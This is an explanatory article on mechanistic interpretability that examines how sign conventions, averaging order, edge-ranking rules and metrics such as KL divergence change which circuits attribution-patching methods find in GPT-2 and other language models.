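# How sign, averaging, cut-off and baseline choices in attribution scores change which circuits are found

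## What is a circuit, and at which steps do researchers make choices in finding one?

In mechanistic interpretability, a field of machine-learning research, researchers try to work out what computation a trained neural network performs by examining and altering its internal activity. They usually pick one thing a language model does reliably, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and look for the small part of the network that produces this behaviour, which they call a circuit. Researchers found the first circuits in language models through long manual work. With newer methods, they score every part of the network for its effect on the behaviour and keep the parts that score highest. They still have to decide how to combine scores from many sentences and how many parts to keep, and different decisions can yield different circuits from the same model.

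### The network as a graph

These networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that successive layers update. Attention heads carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the vector at each position separately. Both take their input from a running total, the residual stream, and add their output to it. Each component's input is therefore the sum of the outputs of everything before it, so researchers can draw the network as a graph with an edge from each component to every later one. The graph ends at the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes a probability for each possible next token.

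Most circuit studies use GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, each of which has 12 heads and one MLP. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in it. The count is high because each head has three separate inputs: a query and a key, which determine where the head attends, and a value, which determines what it copies. If the token embeddings count as a starting component, 31,320 of the edges go into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits.

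A circuit is a subset of these components or edges that is responsible for a behaviour. Researchers differ on how strictly to interpret "responsible". Hanna and colleagues use "circuit" only for the smallest subgraph that still reproduces the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observe that many studies only check that their set of components is sufficient and don't claim it is the smallest.

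### Two tasks

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), one of two tasks that recur throughout this literature. An example prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for which the right next word is "Mary", because that name occurs only once. The task metric is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and gives the right name the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

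That sentence is the clean prompt. A corrupted prompt keeps its form but removes what makes "Mary" the right answer. Wang and colleagues replace the original names with three unrelated ones. Hanna and colleagues change only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which lowers the logit difference between the two candidates from 3.80 to almost zero (0.03). In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task, because the scores can only pick up parts of the network that respond to the difference between the two prompts.

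The Greater-Than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the model should continue with a two-digit number above 41. Since many answers are right, the task metric is the total probability of all years above 41 minus the total for all years up to 41. GPT-2 small scores about 0.81. The corrupted prompt changes the start year to 1701, which makes the model favour years that are too early for the original sentence, and the metric drops to −0.46.

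### Activation patching

Researchers use activation patching to test whether a component matters for a task. They run the model on the corrupted prompt and store its activations. Then they run it on the clean prompt, replace one component's activation with the stored value, let the rest of the computation proceed, and measure how much the task metric, here the logit difference, changes. Patching an edge is narrower because only one downstream component receives the corrupted value, while the others still receive the clean one.

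Researchers can also do the reverse by inserting a clean activation into a corrupted run to see how much of the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that corrupting and restoring can identify different components. Suppose component C produces the right answer only when A and B both supply correct information. Corrupting either A or B alone breaks the behaviour, so researchers find both. Restoring either one alone achieves nothing because the other is still wrong, so a study that only restores will miss both. If C needs just one of the two, researchers find A and B by restoring them individually but miss them by corrupting them individually, because the other still supplies what C needs.

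Exact patching is slow because it takes a separate run of the model for each edge on each prompt. With 1,000 prompts, GPT-2 small would require more than 32 million runs.

### Estimating the effect of every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the patching effect of all edges from two forward runs and one backward pass, the computation that yields gradients. In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the score of the edge from component *u* to component *v* is

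$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s).$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of *u* on the clean prompt *s*, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. Their difference is the change that patching would make to what *v* receives. The gradient $\nabla_v L(s)$ gives, for each number in the input of *v*, how fast the loss *L* would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Multiplying the difference and the gradient entry by entry and adding up the products gives the estimated change in loss.

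For example, imagine an edge with only two dimensions. If corruption changes them by 2 and −1, and the slopes are 0.3 and 0.5, the products are 0.6 and −0.5 and the score is their sum, 0.1. Two sizeable effects nearly cancel even on a single prompt.

A slope holds only near the point where one measures it. The loss may be flat at the clean prompt and steep halfway to the corrupted one, in which case EAP assigns the edge a score near zero although patching it would do real damage. Hanna and colleagues therefore combined EAP with integrated gradients, an older technique for attributing a network's output to its inputs. Their EAP-IG score is

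$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}.$$

This formula keeps the same activation difference but replaces the single gradient with an average over *m* gradients, each from a run on a blend of the two prompts. Here *z* and *z′* without a subscript are the token embeddings of the clean and the corrupted prompt. With *m* = 5, the value they use, the blends are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent clean. With *m* = 1, the formula reduces to EAP. Averaging also makes it possible to use a different loss, the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. On the clean prompt, both this divergence and its gradient are zero, so EAP would score every edge at zero.

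### What a plus or minus sign means

Corrupting an edge that helps the model predict "Mary" lowers the logit difference. Syed and colleagues score the change in the logit difference, so this edge gets a negative score. Hanna and colleagues multiply the metric by −1 to turn it into a loss, so the same edge gets a positive score. Reversing the direction of patching also flips the sign.

| What the score measures | Sign when the part helps | Used by |
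|---|---|---|
| Change in task metric on corrupting a clean run | negative | Syed and colleagues |
| Change in loss on corrupting a clean run | positive | Hanna and colleagues, for EAP-IG |
| Change in task metric on restoring a corrupted run | positive | Zhang and Nanda |
| Change in loss on restoring a corrupted run | negative | |

Specialists describe the same method differently. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, say that EAP and EAP-IG commonly measure restoration, but the papers that introduced both methods define their scores as the effect of corrupting. There is a similar slip in *Edge attribution patching*, a documentation page for the open-source library auto_circuit, where a note gives the activation difference as clean minus corrupted but the code below it computes corrupted minus clean. The developers correctly add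 that the order doesn't matter for their purpose, because they use only the magnitude of the scores. In a study that ranks edges by signed score, the same slip would reverse the ranking.

### Heads that lower the right answer

The sign of a score matters because some important components in the IOI circuit work against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found three name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head), which attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and raise its logit. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower their logits, so patching these heads raises the logit difference. The team called them negative name mover heads and guessed that they make the model's predictions less confident, since a confident mistake increases the training loss more than a cautious one.

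McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, later worked out what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. When earlier components predict a word that already occurs in the passage, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, simple copying would give "love" again, but the head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers ablated everything the head does except this mechanism, 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's output remained. In IOI, the word that earlier heads copy is the correct answer, so the mechanism hurts performance there, although it improves predictions across the training text.

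Negative heads also affect the scores of other heads. If a researcher removes the name movers, the negative heads have nothing left to suppress, so they stop lowering the logit for "Mary" and part of the lost logit difference returns. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of this self-repair to the two negative heads. The measured effect of removing a name mover therefore probably understates its contribution in normal operation.

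Whether researchers notice such heads depends partly on the task metric. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts by swapping one name for the other, they detected both negative heads using the logit difference but only one using the probability of the right answer.

The sign of an effect at a given place in the network can also change during training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) replaced the activation at the second "John" in Pythia 160M, a small open model with published training checkpoints. The replacement raised the average logit difference by 0.95 early in training, when the model still preferred the wrong name, but lowered it by 4.12 in the finished model. They replaced the entire residual stream at that position across three layers, so the result does not show whether a single head or edge caused the reversal.

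### From scores to a circuit

Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation. Researchers compute a score for each input, average the scores to estimate the value for the whole population of inputs, and then select a circuit using a procedure that has its own settings. The steps below describe this process in more detail.

1. Score one edge on one pair of prompts. The researcher has by now chosen a corrupted prompt, a task metric, a direction of patching and a way of computing the effect (exact patching, EAP or EAP-IG).

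2. Add up the score over the dimensions of the activation and over token positions. auto_circuit does both in a single sum, so an edge that helps at one word and hurts at another receives only the balance. A researcher can also keep positions apart, as Wang and colleagues did when they defined their circuit over pairs of a head and a position.

3. Average over prompts. The mean is usual, though some studies take the median. Positive and negative scores can cancel here too, unless the researcher squares them or makes them absolute first.

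4. Keep the sign or drop it. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by magnitude. They note that ranking by signed score would give a circuit that performs better on the task but would discard components whose importance lies in lowering performance.

5. Apply a selection rule. The simplest keeps the *n* highest-ranked edges or all edges above a threshold. Hanna and colleagues instead start at the logits and repeatedly add the strongest edge that leads into the circuit built so far, which prevents edges that lead nowhere. Afterwards they prune components that have no incoming edge left.

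6. Test the circuit against a baseline. The researcher runs the model on clean prompts with every edge outside the circuit set to a replacement value, which may be its activation on the corrupted prompt, an average or zero.

A written description can easily leave the order of steps 3 and 4 unclear. Syed and colleagues define an absolute attribution score, then write that they compute "this score" over a set of prompt pairs and take the mean. Read literally, this is a mean of absolute values. The auto_circuit code, which its developers present as an exact replication, instead sums the signed scores over all prompts and then takes the absolute value.

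### Measuring a circuit and comparing two

The test in step 6 yields a number, which researchers normally rescale. If *c* is the task metric of the circuit, *b* that of the full model on clean prompts and *b′* that of the full model on corrupted prompts, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{c - b'}{b - b'}.$$

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on corrupted prompts. For IOI, with *b* = 3.80 and *b′* = 0.03, a circuit with a logit difference of 3.05 has a faithfulness of 0.80. For Greater-Than, *b′* is −0.46, so a circuit that gives right and wrong years equal probability still scores 0.36, even though it has lost the ability to do the task.

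Other formulas exist, and a percentage alone does not identify which one a study used. In the original Greater-Than study, Hanna and colleagues divided the circuit's probability difference (0.727) by the model's (0.817) to get about 89 percent. With −0.46 as the zero point, the same circuit would score about 93 percent. Wang and colleagues used the gap between the model's logit difference and the circuit's, where 0 is best. Their 26-head IOI circuit has a gap of 0.46, or 13 percent of the model's logit difference.

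A circuit can have high faithfulness even if it leaves out the negative heads. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit without the negative name movers or the backup heads that take over when name movers fail. The gap between its performance and the model's was only 0.1, smaller than the gap for the full circuit. The omission became visible when they removed further heads from both the model and the simpler circuit, because the model's performance held up much better. Mueller and colleagues attribute part of the confusion to researchers using "faithfulness" for two separate aims. Some look for the parts that improve performance, while others look for every part with a strong effect in either direction, and a circuit can serve one aim well and the other badly.

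Researchers compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. If one circuit consists of edges A, B, C and D and another of C, D and E, they share two of five edges, so the index is 0.4. The index can be low even when the circuits overlap substantially. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 score 0.33, and a circuit of 100 edges contained entirely in one of 400 scores 0.25. Low values can still be far above chance, since two random sets of 100 edges from GPT-2 small would share fewer than one edge on average.

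High overlap with a manually found circuit also doesn't guarantee high faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest EAP circuit for IOI that contains at least 90 percent of the manual circuit's components, and its faithfulness was 0. Overlap measures weight every component or edge equally, but a few, such as the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, are often essential.

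## Does it matter whether edges are ranked by signed score or by magnitude?

In this section, a positive score means that an edge helps the model do the task, following the convention of Hanna and colleagues. After averaging each edge's score over the prompts, researchers can rank the edges by signed score, which puts helpful edges at the top, or by magnitude, which can also put edges that hurt the task there.

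A small example shows how much the choice of ranking can change the results. Suppose a model has six edges with scores of 10, −8, 6, 4, −3 and 1, their effects are additive, and the task metric is zero on corrupted prompts. The full model then scores 10, and a circuit's faithfulness is the sum of its edge scores divided by 10.

| Edges kept | Faithfulness, signed ranking | Faithfulness, magnitude ranking |
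|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the signed ranking, every incomplete circuit of two or more edges does the task better than the whole model. With the magnitude ranking, most circuits stay closer to the model, but the two-edge circuit nearly fails because it contains the strongest harmful edge and only one of the helpful edges that outweigh it. The same pattern appears in real networks, although effects there don't add up as neatly.

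Ranking edges by the square of their averaged scores gives the same order as ranking them by magnitude. A score with a larger magnitude also has a larger square, so the top *n* edges are the same for every *n*. In the example, the magnitudes 10, 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1 become 100, 64, 36, 16, 9 and 1. Squaring can change the circuit if researchers do it before averaging, or if they keep the top edges until those edges make up a set share of the total score.

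### Why researchers rank by magnitude

Hanna and colleagues used absolute scores in 2024 because they wanted complete circuits, which include every important component, even those that inhibit the task. Many different circuits can reach a given faithfulness, but Hanna and colleagues expected a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be "relatively unique". They could not show that their own circuits were complete. Removing further parts from both the circuit and the model would test this, but it takes a lot of compute, and which random removals are sensible is unclear.

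Magnitude ranking is still common. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes the usual procedure as averaging edge scores over samples and then keeping the edges with the largest absolute scores. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein language models detect repeated sequences, also averages scores over 500 pairs of inputs and ranks components by absolute score.

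There is some evidence that large scores of either sign identify the right edges. For IOI, Syed and colleagues found only six edges with scores beyond ±0.25 that were outside the manually found circuit, which includes the negative name movers. But ranking by magnitude can also include edges whose harm to the task is overestimated. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they examined an edge with an unusually large EAP score. Corrupting it improved the task metric only slightly, and by less than EAP had estimated. An edge like this can rank high by magnitude, while a signed ranking would put it near the bottom.

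### Two metrics, two circuits

Mueller and colleagues built both aims into their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). They measure faithfulness at many circuit sizes and summarise the resulting curve with two numbers. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a proportion *k* of the model's edges and *f* is its faithfulness, the numbers are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|\,dk.$$

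The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, and outperforming the model raises a circuit's score further. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best, and exceeding the model worsens the score as much as falling short by the same amount.

Mueller and colleagues rank edges by signed score to compute CPR and by magnitude to compute CMD. A single set of scores therefore produces two different series of circuits, one for each metric.

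The published results confirm that CPR and CMD were measured on different circuits. For any single series of circuits, CMD must be at least as large as the difference between CPR and 1, because deviations above and below 1 can cancel in CPR but not in CMD. EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 on IOI in GPT-2 small, so its CMD on the same circuits would have to be at least 0.85, but the reported CMD is 0.03.

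Some methods, such as uniform gradient sampling and information flow routes, only produce scores of zero or more, so ranking by signed score or by magnitude gives the same order. Uniform gradient sampling learns how likely each edge is to belong to the circuit. On the same task, it has a CPR of 0.97 and a CMD of 0.03. Information flow routes scores an edge by how similar one component's output is to the next one's input, and has a CPR of 0.58 and a CMD of 0.42. For each method, the two values add up to 1, as one would expect from a single series of circuits that never outperforms the model.

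A high CPR also mostly reflects the faithfulness of large circuits. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of edges to all of them, and join the points with straight lines. This gives the circuit with half of all edges a weight of 0.4 in the result and the complete model a weight of 0.25. The five smallest sizes, up to 2 percent of edges, have a combined weight of about 0.03, although Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits of 1 to 2 percent. Random circuits score 0.25 on GPT-2, the same amount that the complete model contributes by itself.

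The complete model always has a faithfulness of 1, so a CPR of 1.85 means that the incomplete circuits had an average faithfulness of about 2.1. They gave the right name roughly twice the advantage that GPT-2 gives it. Exact patching produces an even higher CPR of 2.30, so errors in gradient estimates are not the only cause. A circuit like this helps show what drives the right answer, but it is a poor description of how the full model produces its smaller advantage for that answer.

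### Mixing the two rankings

For a competition built on MIB, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, 2025) looked for a compromise between ranking edges by signed score and ranking them by magnitude. They used EAP-IG scores and changed only how they selected edges.

They first computed the scores on ten samples of the training data. In GPT-2 on IOI, 9.1 percent of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative score in others. In Qwen-2.5, an open model with half a billion parameters, the figure was 6.5 percent on multiple-choice questions. They left out edges whose mean score was almost exactly zero, but they don't say how large the scores were for the remaining edges that changed sign. If those scores were small, few of these edges would have come near the top of either ranking.

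The team then tried three changes, the first of which was a positive-negative ratio. To build a circuit of 100 edges with a ratio of 0.6, they take the 60 edges with the highest positive scores, then fill the other 40 places with the largest remaining magnitudes of either sign. A ratio of 0 gives the magnitude ranking, and a ratio of 1 gives the signed ranking if there are enough positive edges. The rule is meant to address the problem in the two-edge circuit above, where a magnitude ranking admits strong harmful edges before the helpful ones that balance them.

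The second change is a bootstrap filter. The team drew ten new samples of the same size from the existing data, allowing repeats, to see how much the scores varied, and discarded edges whose sign seemed uncertain. The third change replaces the usual greedy selection with integer linear programming, an optimisation method that finds the connected circuit with the highest total score.

These are their results on the validation data. Lower is better for CMD and higher is better for CPR.

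| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, ratio | CMD, bootstrap | CMD, integer program | CPR, greedy | CPR, bootstrap | CPR, integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.0411 | 0.0221 | 0.0965 | 0.0370 | 2.93 | 3.19 | 2.92 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.0254 | 0.0217 | 0.2849 | 0.0242 | 2.26 | 2.62 | 2.19 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.0564 | 0.0606 | 0.0350 | 0.0646 | 5.44 | 5.61 | 5.35 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.1403 | 0.1484 | 0.3260 | 0.1348 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
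| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.1234 | 0.1058 | 0.0906 | 0.1253 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 1.82 |
| Gemma-2, school science | 0.0417 | 0.0548 | 0.0489 | 0.0477 | 1.92 | 1.98 | 1.92 |

The ratio rule nearly halves CMD for GPT-2 on IOI, but it improves CMD in only three of the six settings and worsens it in the other three. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the team chose the best ratio for each setting on the same validation data.

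The bootstrap filter raises CPR in every setting but worsens CMD in four of them. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, CMD becomes eleven times as large. One possible reason is that the filter leaves too few edges to fill the large circuits, which dominate both metrics. Leaving out weak or harmful edges does little damage to CPR, but CMD also gets worse when a circuit lacks the harmful edges that lower the full model's performance.

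Integer programming adds little. It improves CMD in three settings and worsens it in three, and it clearly improves CPR in only one. In early experiments it found circuits with much higher total scores than greedy selection did, but these circuits were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the attribution scores are too far from the edges' true importance for better optimisation to help much.

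They also tested nine ratios, from 0.3 to 0.9, in combination with integer programming, but the results are hard to reconcile with their description. The ratio sets a minimum share of positive edges, so a lower ratio restricts the program less and should give results closer to those without a ratio. In their table, the results for ratios of 0.6 and above exactly match those without a ratio in all six settings, while the results for lower ratios mostly do not. This test therefore can't show which share of positive edges works best.

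The gains are small on the public test data. The team reports CMD there only for the ratio rule combined with integer programming. This combination lowers CMD from 0.0308 to 0.0294 for GPT-2 on IOI and raises it from 0.0658 to 0.0760 for Gemma-2. The competition's organisers, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), however, call the team's CMD scores especially strong in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* and suggest that its selection methods may make a circuit behave more like the whole model.

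However, their comparison is flawed because the results are presented as coming from the private test data, but the figures for the older methods match those that Mueller and colleagues published for the public test data. The team's combined method looks weaker against the private figures that Mueller and colleagues also published for EAP-IG. It lowers CMD by 0.01 in three of nine settings, ties in four, and does worse in two, both on multiple choice (0.07 against 0.06 for Gemma-2 and 0.45 against 0.14 for Llama-3.1). On IOI, its CPR is the same as plain EAP-IG's for GPT-2 (1.89), slightly lower for Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, and clearly higher only for Llama-3.1 (2.39 against 2.04).

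### A confidence interval that is too narrow

The bootstrap filter is also much less strict than it appears. For each edge, Nikankin and colleagues compute the mean score $\mu_e$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_e$ over $\tau$ bootstrap runs. They keep the edge if the interval

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96 \cdot \frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

lies entirely on one side of a threshold, and they describe this as a 95 percent confidence interval.

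Dividing by $\sqrt{\tau}$ is a mistake if the interval is meant to show how well the data determine an edge's score. Each bootstrap run averages over a full-sized sample of prompts, so the spread of these averages, $\sigma_e$, already estimates the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's average and the true one. Dividing $\sigma_e$ by $\sqrt{\tau}$ shows only how precisely the team has measured the mean of its bootstrap runs. That precision improves with every extra run, even though the runs add no new prompts.

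With ten runs, the interval is about a third as wide as it should be. For an edge with a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.008 across runs, the team's formula gives an interval from 0.005 to 0.015, so the edge counts as reliably positive. Without the extra division, the interval runs from −0.006 to 0.026, so the sign is uncertain.

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the interval contains the true score about 45 percent of the time instead of 95 percent. With a threshold of zero, an edge with no real effect would pass more than half the time. An edge can also pass even when a quarter of the bootstrap runs give it the opposite sign, so the filter does not ensure consistent signs as intended.

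The formula also makes edge selection depend on the number of runs, because more runs narrow the interval and let more edges through. For Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice, CPR falls from 1.39 with five runs to 1.25 with ten and 1.08 with fifteen, which is below the 1.24 of greedy selection without a filter. For GPT-2 on IOI, CPR rises slightly with more runs. The filter's measured effect on CPR is still valid, but it does not show that the remaining edges have a reliable sign. A correct interval would remove more edges, but these results do not show whether that would raise CPR further.

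### Metrics that cannot be negative

Some researchers lose the sign before ranking edges, through their choice of metric. KL divergence is popular because it works for any task, but it is never negative, so it doesn't show whether an edge helps or hurts performance.

Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.7 and "John" 0.3. Patching a helpful edge changes these to 0.5 and 0.5, which lowers the logit difference by 0.85. Patching a harmful edge changes them to 0.85 and 0.15, which raises the logit difference by 0.89. The KL divergence is 0.08 for the helpful edge and 0.07 for the harmful one, so the two edges get almost the same KL score. If researchers patch single edges exactly in a clean run, every KL score is zero or positive, so the signed and magnitude rankings are identical.

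Plain EAP cannot use KL divergence, because the gradient of the divergence is zero on the clean prompt. The gradient with respect to a token's logit is *q* − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability in the original model and *q* is its probability in the current run. Without a patch, the two are equal. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using task metrics such as the logit difference. EAP-IG avoids it because most of its gradients come from blended prompts, where the two probabilities differ.

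The same formula implies that EAP-IG can produce negative scores even with KL divergence. The model is usually less sure of "Mary" on a blended prompt than on the clean one. Corrupting an edge that suppresses "Mary" raises that token's logit, which lowers the divergence from the original output. Researchers who combine EAP-IG with KL divergence therefore still have to choose between ranking edges by signed score and by magnitude.

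Ranking edges by magnitude may not be enough to recover the harmful components in one task that Hanna and colleagues tested, where GPT-2 must name the category of a word, such as "gems" after "diamonds, and other". Using EAP-IG with KL divergence, they found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, but circuits based on exact patching scores performed much worse. They warned that the EAP-IG circuit might score well because it leaves out heads that lower performance.

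ACDC, an older method introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), has a similar weakness. It starts with the whole network, works backwards from the output, and permanently deletes an edge if doing so raises the KL divergence by less than a set threshold. ACDC therefore always deletes an edge whose removal lowers the divergence, however strong the edge's effect. On IOI, Conmy and colleagues failed to recover the negative heads when they used the logit difference. With KL divergence, they recovered these heads only at very small thresholds, which let many more edges into the circuit.

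Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, drop the sign in another way. They collect gradients for several paraphrases of each prompt, extract the main directions these gradients share, and score each component by the squared size of its part in those directions. The scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a head supports the answer or suppresses it. The ten highest-scoring heads for IOI in GPT-2 all belong to the known circuit, but researchers need a further experiment to learn what each one does.

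### Heads that write and heads that cancel

A negative score means that a component hurts the task, which it can do without suppressing anything. The negative name movers in GPT-2 have negative scores because they suppress the right name, but a head that suppresses the wrong name helps the task. Dahiya and Blondin found both harmful copying and helpful suppression in Pythia models on IOI. Early in training, a group of heads copies the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Replacing their output with an average raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160M model, so these heads would have negative scores although they promote a name. Later in training, another head learns to lower the repeated name. Transplanting its finished parameters into the early models recovered 35 to 68 percent of the total improvement from training. A signed ranking would keep this suppressing head and drop the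 copying ones.

Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, shows how much a signed ranking can leave out. Wang tested whether three Pythia models can infer a rule from four examples in the prompt, such as "label a pair of numbers A if their sum is above 7 and B otherwise". Wang looked for attention heads that respond to the labels in the examples, then measured each head's direct effect on the answer and divided the heads into "writers", which support the correct label, and "cancellers", which suppress it. Across two families of rules and three model sizes, there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head once for each task it appeared in.

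Setting the cancellers' output to zero raised accuracy in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the smallest model, on one family of rules, removing the writers lowered the log-probability advantage of the correct label by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both barely changed it. A circuit chosen by signed score would contain the writers and omit an opposing group that is just as strong. However, the models could barely do these tasks, scoring 55 to 61 percent with two possible labels, so strong cancellers may be less common where a model performs well.

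Magnitude ranking did not recover both groups either. For each task, Wang took the 20 heads that had the largest absolute effect when their output was replaced with its average. For the first family of rules, these included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. For the second family, they included 16 of the 27 writers but only 1 of the 13 cancellers. Part of this mismatch probably arises because the ranking uses a head's total effect, including its effect through later components, while the two roles depend only on its direct effect. Even so, a researcher who looked only at magnitudes would have found mostly suppression in one task and mostly support in the other, without knowing which was which.

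The roles also depend on the task. Wang took the cancellers from the first family of rules, where they had worked against the correct label, and removed them while the same model was producing antonyms. The logit of the correct answer fell by 1.56, so the cancellers as a group were supporting the correct antonym.

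## What changes if the sign is removed before averaging over prompts rather than after?

An edge can help the model on one prompt and hurt it on another, even within a single task. If researchers average the signed scores and then take the absolute value, these effects cancel and the edge ranks low. If they take absolute values first, the same edge can rank near the top. Both procedures fit the phrase "absolute attribution score", so a reader may not be able to tell which one produced a circuit.

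### Four ways to summarise one edge

Suppose an edge has scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ on $n$ prompts, where a positive score means that the edge helps. Researchers can combine these scores into a single number in at least four ways.

| Summary | Formula | What happens to the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | $m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$ | It stays |
| Absolute value of the mean | $\lvert m \rvert$ | It goes after averaging |
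| Mean absolute value | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert s_i \rvert$ | It goes before averaging |
| Root mean square | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2}$ | It goes before averaging |

The absolute value of the mean is never larger than the mean absolute value, which is never larger than the root mean square. All three are equal if the edge has the same score on every prompt.

The root mean square depends on how much the scores vary. Their variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and multiplying out the square gives

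$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - m)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2 - m^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2} = \sqrt{m^2 + v}.$$

If two edges have the same mean, the one whose effect varies more across prompts has the higher root mean square. The difference is largest for edges that matter on only a few prompts. An edge that scores 5 on 10 prompts out of 1,000 and zero on the rest has a mean of 0.05 and a root mean square of 0.5. An edge that scores 0.5 on every prompt has the same root mean square, but is ten times higher on the other three summaries.

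Four invented edges show how far the summaries can disagree.

| Edge | Scores on four prompts | Signed mean | Absolute value of the mean | Mean absolute value | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 7, 0, 0, 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| D | −2.5, −2.5, −2.5, −2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Top two | | A, C | D, A | B, D | C, B |

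If a researcher keeps two edges, each summary gives a different circuit. The signed mean and the mean absolute value give circuits with no edge in common, as do the absolute value of the mean and the root mean square. Any other pair of circuits shares one edge, which gives a Jaccard index of 1/3. Only B and C make the result depend on whether the sign is removed before or after averaging. If all edges had steady scores like A and D, the order would make no difference.

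Some studies use the median, the middle score when the scores are in order. It is 2 for A, 0 for both B and C, and −2.5 for D. Ranked by the magnitude of the median, D and A come first, as they do with the absolute value of the mean. The median differs from the mean mainly for C, because a single extreme score does not affect the median. This protects against one badly wrong estimate but misses any edge that matters on fewer than half of the prompts. If researchers take absolute values first and then the median, B and D come first.

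With exact patching, the signed mean is the change in the average task metric when researchers corrupt the edge on every prompt. Corrupting B leaves the average logit difference unchanged, although it shifts the logit difference up or down by 3 on each prompt. Researchers usually measure faithfulness by comparing averages over prompts, so leaving B out of a circuit doesn't lower its score, even though the circuit then differs from the full model on every prompt. If a circuit should match the model prompt by prompt, the mean absolute value or the root mean square is a better measure of the effect of removing a single edge.

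### Errors that do not average out

Errors in the scores also affect these summaries differently. EAP gives the same scores each time it is run on the same prompts, but they only estimate the effects that exact patching would measure. Syed and colleagues compared the two methods in their small documentation model and found a fairly weak correlation, with an R² of 0.27. The slope of the fitted line suggested that EAP overestimates effects by a factor of about two.

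Suppose an edge has no real effect, but its estimated score on each prompt contains a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The summaries then have the following average values.

| Number of prompts | Absolute value of the mean | Mean absolute value | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.80 | about 1 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.80 | about 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.80 | about 1 |

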